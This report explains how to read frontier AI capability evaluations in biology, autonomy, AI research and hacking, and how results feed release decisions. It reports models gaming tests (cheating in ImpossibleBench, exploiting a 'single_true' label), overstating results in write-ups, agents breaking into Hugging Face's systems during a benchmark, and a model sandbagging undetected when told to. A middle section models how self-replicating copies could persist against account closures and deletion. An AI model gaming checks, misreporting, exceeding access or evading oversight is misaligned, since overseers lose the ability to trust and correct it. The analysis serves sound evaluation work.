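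The researchers also measured partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit, but they are also consistent with no benefit or with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

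Even this trial guaranteed many of the conditions for success. Every task used established techniques. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, ready-made DNA fragments, unlimited attempts, and sequencing results within a day. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, much as an agent on a cyber range has to sort targets from decoys. But they didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy anything, get past a supplier's checks, avoid attention, or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

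Other conditions made the work harder than it might be outside the study. Participants couldn't ask anyone for technical help, study the tasks at home or keep working after the session ended. A success rate of about 6% could therefore overstate or understate how often a real beginner would succeed.

### Plans on paper and work at the bench

Uplift trials that end with a written answer have often produced more striking results.

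| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Biology questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists, 12 with Mythos Preview and 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 | A written protocol for producing a virus | 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
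| Reflection AI, November 2026 | 20 people without a science education, 10 with Beam and 10 with Kimi K3 | A written plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus | Median score of zero with either model |

The first two trials used largely the same generation of models, so better AI can't explain the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues' beginners outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, but the models often did better alone than with a beginner using them. A user can answer a keyed question by giving it to the model and copying the reply, but in a laboratory they have to act on the reply. They can still fail with a good answer, for example by contaminating the cells.

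In Anthropic's trial, graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Mythos Preview clearly improved the protocols, but even the best one had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Counting only working protocols would have given both groups a score of zero and missed the improvement. How much the improvement matters depends on whether the user could find and fix the remaining mistakes, which a paper exercise can't measure. Anthropic says a significant gap would remain between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

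Reflection AI's trial had no group working without AI, so it can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but can't show how much either model helped. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help, but ten people per model are too few to tell whether that user's score was a fluke or whether a small share of users can get much further.

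The participants differed between trials too. A PhD biologist can recognise some bad advice and knows what to ask next. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

### Do knowledge tests overstate the risk?

Hong and colleagues argue that strong scores on biology benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps people in the lab. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The timing of the results supports this argument, because by mid-2025 the leading model had already outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took VCT, yet beginners using models of that generation rarely finished the core tasks.

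An opposing argument is that the trial understates what newer models can do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI models. The models often gave wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the correct ones. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial with newer models could turn out differently. SecureBio builds several of the tests in question, so it has a stake in the debate.

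The results of individual tasks give this argument some support. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique, yet more than half of the beginners did it without AI. Assembling DNA required the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and they often got both wrong. So hands-on skill doesn't seem to have been the only barrier, and may not have been the main one in every task.

But better advice doesn't guarantee a finished experiment, and current models still make mistakes that beginners would miss. Testers of Mythos 5.1 reported that it gave quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into their plans.

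More skilled AI users might also do better. In an exercise that Anthropic reported in September 2026, PhD-level biologists worked with AI specialists on plans to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with a plant-disease specialist from those without one. But there were only five teams, everyone had advanced training, and nobody tested the plans. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

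Modest benefits on individual tasks can still combine into a large benefit overall. If AI made each of a project's four separate stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success of the whole project would be almost four times as likely. Hong and colleagues' pooled model shows no sign of such compounding, since its estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32. But the interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35, and the trial left out the stages before and after the laboratory work.

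No published randomised laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models yet. Reflection AI said in November that its laboratory trials were at an early stage, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of hands-on skill. Until such results are available, estimates for current models have to combine recent results from written tests with laboratory results from models more than a year old.

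## Judging autonomy and AI research tests with known solutions

Tests of autonomous work measure what an AI model can do without human help, such as writing a large program, training another model or copying itself to a new computer. Evaluators treat these abilities as dangerous because a model that could do AI research alone might produce stronger models faster than anyone could check them, and one that could copy itself might be hard to shut down. In most of these tests, a person has already done the task, a program checks whether the result is acceptable, and the environment doesn't change while the model works, so q is 1 and d is 0 in the earlier formula, as on The Last Ones.

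### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomous work is the time horizon, which AISI also uses for its hacking tests. METR explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt each task with much the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would.

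The model then attempts each task six times. A program scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

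Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's May 2026 risk report, which estimates that the best public models succeed on 50% of tasks that take a person about 12 hours and 80% of tasks that take about 1.5 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore far from doing 12 hours of work dependably. The two estimates imply that b is about two-thirds, and the same curve predicts 31% success on a 40-hour task and 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than about 44 seconds. The 44-second figure is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more short tasks to measure.

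A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. With an even chance on each task, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of them, instead of about two-thirds. Someone misusing the model would therefore gain less from repeated attempts than the 50% figure suggests.

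### Hours that nobody measured

The human times are least certain for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes horizons too short. If half of the professionals give up on a task and the others finish in four hours, the task is harder than its four-hour label suggests, and solving it should count as more than a four-hour success. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor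 of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the growth rate is much better established than any one model's horizon.

The fitted curve also adds uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

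Even with these errors, time horizons have clearly grown. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

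Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's 2025 estimate of a seven-month doubling time is out of date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account of the new report.

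### Messier tasks

METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, and its researchers tried early on to find out how much that mattered. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, rated METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, giving a task one point for each feature it had. The features included an environment that changes by itself, mistakes that can't be undone, limited resources, an opponent who exploits errors, and no clear statement of how the work will be scored.

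The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, by about eight percentage points per point of messiness. But success rates rose over time at a similar pace on the cleaner and messier tasks.

These results are from early 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. They support a lower estimate for messy work at any given time, but they also suggest that models would eventually reach the same success rate on messy tasks as on cleaner ones. The finding can't be extended directly to real research projects. Going from 3 messiness points to 12, at eight percentage points each, would subtract 72 percentage points, which is more than many models' whole success rate, so the relationship can't stay that steep.

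A model working in the world would also face several of these features at once. For example, if it sends a suspicious payment, a bank may freeze the account. The model then can't undo the mistake, its environment has changed, and somebody is looking for it.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring is another reason that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed the passing code and judged that none of it could go into the project as it was. The code lacked documentation or adequate tests, or was poorly written. Fixing it would have taken another 20 to 30 minutes on average.

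A later comparison found a smaller gap. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months*, project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because the code was of poor quality or broke conventions. Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, so some of these rejections would occur even if the model wrote code as well as a person does.

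The right standard for judging code in a capability estimate depends on what the code is for. Passing the tests can be a fair measure for misuse such as writing a program to steal passwords once, because the criminal may not care whether it has documentation. Human review is better for estimating whether a model could maintain a large AI company's code without supervision, because maintainers have to work with a change for years and need it to be readable.

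Under either standard, a run should not count as a success if the model cheated, as many models did in ImpossibleBench. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. If the scoring program reported 50% success on those tasks, the rate of legitimate success would be at most 42%.

### Self-replication in parts

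AISI divides its autonomy tests into three groups: skills that come before dangerous ones, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication. Self-replication means a model copying itself to other computers without permission. RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for self-replication, tests the component skills separately because letting a model attempt the full task on the internet would be reckless.

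In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages of self-replication, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and stay there. AISI says several of these abilities were improving, but "only in controlled, simplified environments".

Multiplying the success rates of a task's parts assumes that each success leaves the model exactly where the next test begins. For example, a hypothetical model that obtained a computer 80% of the time, copied itself 60% of the time and kept the copy running 50% of the time would, on this assumption, complete all three stages 24% of the time. But a test of copying might provide a working account on a rented computer, while a model that had obtained its own account might have one with too little memory or a credit limit of $50.

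It also assumes that nobody tries to stop the model. Cloud companies check customers' identities, payment companies look for fraud, and both can close accounts. If such checks stopped half of the otherwise successful attempts at each of the three stages, the chance of success would fall from 24% to 3%. A model could then try other companies. Ten independent attempts at 3% each would give it a 26% chance of at least one success, though the chance would be lower if the companies shared information about suspicious customers.

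Resistance can also come after the test would have ended. If the computer's owner had a 10% chance each day of finding and deleting the copy, the copy would last ten days on average. The number of copies would grow only if each one made, on average, more than one working copy before being deleted. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, one attempt a day would produce an average of 0.3 new copies per copy, and the copies would probably die out. Four attempts a day would produce 1.2, and their number would tend to grow.

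A small change in speed or persistence could therefore matter more than a large change in any one stage's score. Evaluators could learn things that multiplying separate success rates can't show if they joined neighbouring stages in an isolated test, added simulated companies that refuse orders and close accounts, and recorded how many attempts a copy makes before it is deleted.

### Research with the answer withheld

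AI research has the same scoring problem as other work, and the researcher also has to decide which idea to try. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that had already seen the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

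Epoch AI's task still had a known human solution, so the low scores can't be explained by the lack of one. But the newer models' higher scores measure more than the ability to invent a method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions that no program could grade. These were the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personalities that language models can adopt and the other about detecting when tabular data has changed. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and open internet access. The papers' human authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

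They scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to its computing environment and hundreds of experiments. Its first ideas resembled the authors' own, but it dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In the first project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It used less than half its budget on each project.

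The agent's internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, even when the criticism called for a different experiment. Kirgis and colleagues note that these reviews might provide a useful training signal, but the researchers can't tell whether the reviewer recognised good research or rejected everything. Both papers were bad, so the test lacked a good one for comparison, just as a hacking benchmark made up entirely of flawed programs lacks sound ones.

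This agent kept replacing ambitious claims with negative ones, but unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, it didn't hide or misrepresent results. In the second project, it tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Giving up early was a mistake on a question that people had already answered. In ordinary research, where many ideas fail, the same habit would sometimes save money, so this design may penalise it too heavily.

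Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. The researchers acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they have a public position in the debate. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent set-up produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the first set-up caused the original failures. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on technical errors that it couldn't fix.

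METR's November report provides similar evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### When some of the tasks may be impossible

Companies' records of real work come with no guarantee that the tasks are solvable, because researchers often give an agent a task without knowing whether it can be done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built a "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported OpenAI's figures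 for delegated research. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such data contradict METR's horizons. For September 1, Naam compares an estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success with OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a separate index of model ability. METR's own 80% figure for public models was 1.5 hours in the spring. Doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached a little over four hours by September, still about 20 times OpenAI's figure.

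Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to this comparison. They could affect it greatly, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. On the earlier curve, the model's horizon is 12 hours at 50% success and 90 minutes at 80%. If 15% of tasks at every length have no solution, the model must solve 94% of the solvable ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon then falls to about 11 minutes and its 50% horizon to about 7 hours, although its skill hasn't changed. If more than 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

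Impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The same curve predicts 72% success on a three-hour task, or 61% if 15% of tasks are impossible. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks about that long. Real tasks are also messier, their instructions leave more out, and a researcher's standards may be higher than a scoring program's. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed. If skilled researchers also failed many of them, the company's figures would understate what the agents can do.

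### Work that a computer can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their explanation concerns whether the result is easy to check, which is different from whether an answer is known to exist, as the examples in this table show.

| | A program can check the result | People have to judge it |
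|---|---|---|
| People already have an answer | METR's software tasks, Epoch AI's training method | Kirgis and colleagues' research questions |
| Nobody knows whether there is an answer | Open mathematical problems | METR's request for useful new tests |

Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can solve problems without a guarantee that a solution exists. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Nobody had known whether it was true or could be proved. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which is written in a language that lets a computer check every step.

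That result fits the claim by Kapoor and colleagues, because the proof was checkable. But it counts against the stronger claim that models succeed only where a checker can guide them towards the answer. A proof checker can confirm each step without revealing which approach will work. In July, a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) calls it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

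People may have supplied some of the judgment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. Published proofs also leave out the problems on which models failed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Tao's count from before the autumn proofs, with about fifty problems solved with AI help and six hundred still unsolved. Tao then saw AI as solving the easiest ones. The Riemann hypothesis no longer fits that description, but calculating a success rate still requires counting the failures.

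There is therefore fairly good evidence that checking makes a large difference, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions at one point in time, and Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly covers only June to October. To measure a trend, evaluators would have to give several generations of models comparable open-ended questions and use reviewers who don't know which model or person produced each answer.

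Dangerous work can be easy or hard to check. A model that copies itself can check whether the copy is running. In AI research, a computer can measure whether a change makes training faster, and AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that companies already use agents productively for this. It is harder to check whether a choice of what to research was a good one. If agents made half of a project a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go about twice as fast.

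Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A speedup of that size could be dangerous, and it doesn't require a model that can do research alone, because people there can choose the questions and leave the checkable parts to agents. An evaluator who relied only on tests of fully autonomous research, such as the one by Kirgis and colleagues, could record a failure and miss the speedup.

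## Stating the result and using it in a release decision

Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff report the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires them to include anything that should affect how the committee interprets the results. For a hacking test, that means at least the type of target, the model's starting access, any hints, the defenders, the budget, the safeguards and the number of runs.

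### Rewriting a headline

In April 2026, The Decoder covered AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview under the subheading "Anthropic's Claude Mythos can autonomously hack corporate networks". The article explains that the network was a simulation, but someone who read only the subheading would think that AISI had tested several real ones. The word "can" is also true of any success rate above zero. The results support a narrower sentence:

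> In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It started inside the network without credentials. The network had a planted route to follow and no defenders.

AISI didn't say in its post whether Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were on, so a complete record would list that as unknown. The date matters because a newer version of the model did better a month later. The Decoder then reported that Mythos Preview had cleared both of AISI's ranges, which is true if one success is enough to clear a range.

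The same list of conditions also works for a test with no planted route. The right-hand column below describes a web browser attack reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Condition | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | GPT-6 Astra on a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A simulated company network with planted flaws | A widely used browser with no planted flaws |
| Starting access | Inside the network, without credentials | Source code, copies of the program and research tools |
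| Hints | Not stated in AISI's post | The goal only, with no ideas from experts |
| Defenders | None | None mentioned |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt | Up to 64 helper agents; success took 29 hours, then 12 more |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated for this test |
| Successes | 3 of 10 attempts | One described, number of attempts not stated |

Which users a result applies to depends on the safeguards in place during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its benchmark results come from access through Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for defensive security work, and not from the default version. Those scores estimate what Astra could do for a trusted user or for someone who got past its restrictions. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so an ordinary criminal would usually get less out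 of it. A company should publish both the benchmark scores and the refusal rate, because the safeguards could fail while the ability remains.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. The rating also applies if the model can devise and carry out a complete new kind of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

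Both conditions require more than tests with known or planted flaws, such as CyberGym and The Last Ones, can measure. But neither mentions a security team, so a model could be rated Critical for breaking into hardened systems that nobody monitors. The rating therefore doesn't show that the model could avoid getting caught.

Meta's first hacking threshold is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected according to best practice, for example with every security update installed and a second login check after the password. The Last Ones falls far short of that standard. Zero Energy comes closer, but it lacked recent updates. Another Meta threshold covers finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws before defenders can find and fix them. Testing for that would also require estimating how fast the defenders work.

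Both of Meta's thresholds appear in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum found that its members' thresholds had converged on two dangers, AI that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and AI that carries out whole attacks alone. Members had not agreed on what counts as best practice in security, or on how much help to an attacker is "significant".

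The Forum also acknowledges that capture-the-flag tasks give models a specific objective, while real attackers face more ambiguity, and that ranges without defenders may be unrealistic. It advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination would establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. The benchmarks its members cited include CVE-Bench, CyberGym and Cybench, whose tasks all have guaranteed solutions. At the start of 2026, companies were therefore relying partly on tests of known flaws to judge whether models had crossed thresholds about well-protected targets.

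### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1, after more tests, and released the model two days later. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. The table lists the main evidence.

| Test | What the testers knew or provided | Astra's result |
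|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with descriptions and patches | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | 20 known flaws, published after Astra's training data ended | Well above GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | Above GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges with source code, nearly all involving flaws not yet public | 10 solved, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
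| Expert-supervised tests | A goal and source code, with no planted flaw | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system |
| FrontierCyber | A goal, with no planted flaw | 86 of 226 solved, none on a fully hardened target |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence for the Critical rating. Astra got the patch for each flaw, and it earned full credit if any of five attempts ended with its own code running. A model with a 50% chance on each attempt would earn full credit on about 97% of flaws. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one from 2024 and used that.

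OpenAI built the newer set to reduce this problem, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while working on that set. Those discoveries support the rating more directly than the score does, because nobody had told the model the flaws existed.

The expert-supervised tests come closest to the wording of the threshold. The experts could step in for safety and check results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra needed 29 hours to break through a browser's protections and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release, where the victim only had to open a web file.

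In the operating system test, Astra found within 12 hours how an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to it first. OpenAI's two accounts differ on how many flaws the attack used. *Path to Astra* describes an attack that combined several, while the system card describes several discoveries but only one flaw used.

A browser and an operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't report how many other products it tried or how often Astra failed. Irregular judged that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI describes the browser and operating system in its own tests as hardened, so the two organisations may use the word differently. The Forum had described such a lack of agreement in February.

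OpenAI had less evidence in September for the second condition, a complete attack from only a high-level goal. Astra solved nine of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios at least once, but not reliably. Although it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, it was not noticeably better at evasion, scoring 52% on Irregular's separate evasion tasks against Sol's 51%. Zero Energy provided stronger evidence in December, though no security team responded to the attack.

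The rating is a reasonable judgment, and it depends on the tests without planted flaws. OpenAI would still have had evidence of autonomous attacks on widely used products without ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but those two benchmarks alone would have shown only that Astra was very good at exploiting flaws that other people had found.

### Which mistake costs more

On August 7, OpenAI had only preliminary results, but it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The usual argument for such caution is that missing a real danger is worse than guarding against one that doesn't exist. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and few product delays could do that much damage.

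Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger, and C the cost of unnecessary safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

p > C ÷ (C + M)

If missing the danger would cost 99 times as much as needless caution, the company should act whenever p is above 1%.

The formula supports acting on a small probability, but not exaggerating it. If evaluators raise p from 0.5% to 2% to be careful, and executives also apply the 1% rule, the company has been cautious twice and may not realise it. Evaluators should report their best estimate with its uncertainty and leave the caution to the executives.

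Needless caution can also be more burdensome than it first appears. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training, "great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checked. The Astra estimate was responsible for only part of this burden. OpenAI paused the training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, and better isolation and monitoring would have been useful even if Astra had turned out to be less capable.

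Restricting a model can also hamper defenders. OpenAI expected its launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate security work. It first offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. During that time, other defenders couldn't use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but attackers could still search for those flaws with other models.

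False alarms also reduce trust in later warnings, which makes a real danger more likely to be missed. If nine out of ten warnings prove false, governments and companies may ignore the tenth. The formula leaves this effect out because it treats each decision separately. The effect is also hard to measure, since a warning can look false when people prevented the harm by acting on it.

An exaggerated claim can also misdirect effort. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing security updates regularly, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs. That advice suits a model known to defeat weakly defended networks. A business owner who believed that AI could break into any company might conclude that these basics were pointless.

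The case for erring on the side of caution is therefore strongest for decisions that can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it). It is weaker for restrictions that a company can lift in a few weeks, especially if they mainly hold back defenders.

### What an easy test can rule out

A guaranteed solution and an absent defender both make an attack easier. If a model still fails, it would probably also fail against a real target that requires the same skills. A success is less informative because the easy conditions may explain it.

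Suppose a dangerous model passes an easy test 95% of the time and a harmless one 60%, and the evaluators initially think the model they are testing is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. But if poor prompting and broken tasks make the dangerous model fail 30% of the time and the harmless one 50%, a failure lowers the chance only to about 38%.

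OpenAI's framework partly follows this logic. If a model scores below preset levels on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model hasn't reached a dangerous threshold and recommend no further action. If the results are less clear, the group can ask for deeper research, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The framework also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models. A low score therefore needs rechecking when agent software improves.

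OpenAI applied similar reasoning to biology. It gave Astra laboratory measurements for about half of 411 altered versions of SHP2, a human protein, and asked it to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40, below the provisional warning level of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI argues that the task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability at the Critical level.

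That is plausible but not certain, because a narrower task isn't always easier. The test requires accurate predictions across many variants, whereas a designer might need only one variant that works and could learn from failed experiments. OpenAI set the warning level partly by surveying 14 experts and expects to revise it.

Another of its protein tests shows why low scores need checking. Each question offered five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to its target. Some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from a label containing the words "single_true". Yet the final model scored 0%, when random guessing should score about 20%. The zero probably reflects how the model answered or how the test was scored more than the model's knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has retired the test.

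A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This weakens any claim of low risk that depends on the model failing tests, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. The framework's remedy is to test in a way that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

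Once a model succeeds on an easy test, the company can no longer use that test to argue that the risk is low. OpenAI has stopped using its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench to test hacking because the best models now solve nearly everything in them. Success can also be direct evidence of danger when the threat is as easy to carry out as the test, such as an attack on an unmonitored server with a published flaw. For harder threats, success on an easy test needs support from other tests, such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial in biology.

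### Questions to ask of a system card

- Did the testers know that every task had a solution? If so, the score doesn't reflect how many real targets have a way in.
- Did the model get a description, a location, a patch or a triggering input? The score then applies mainly to flaws that are already public.
- Could the model have seen the answers in training? Old flaws and published solutions can raise a score without any new skill.
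- Were there tasks with no solution? Without them, the false-report rate is unknown.
- Did anyone respond to alerts, and were the usual protections on? A score from an unwatched or weakened target is too high for a well-run one.
- Is the score an average or the best of several attempts? Some real targets allow only one.
- Was the model still improving when its budget ran out? If so, the score is too low for an attacker who can pay more.
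- Did the testers examine the failures? Broken tasks, refusals, a weak agent set-up or deliberate underperformance can all make a capable model look safe.
- Did anyone carry out the work, or only write a plan? A correct protocol can still fail in a beginner's hands.
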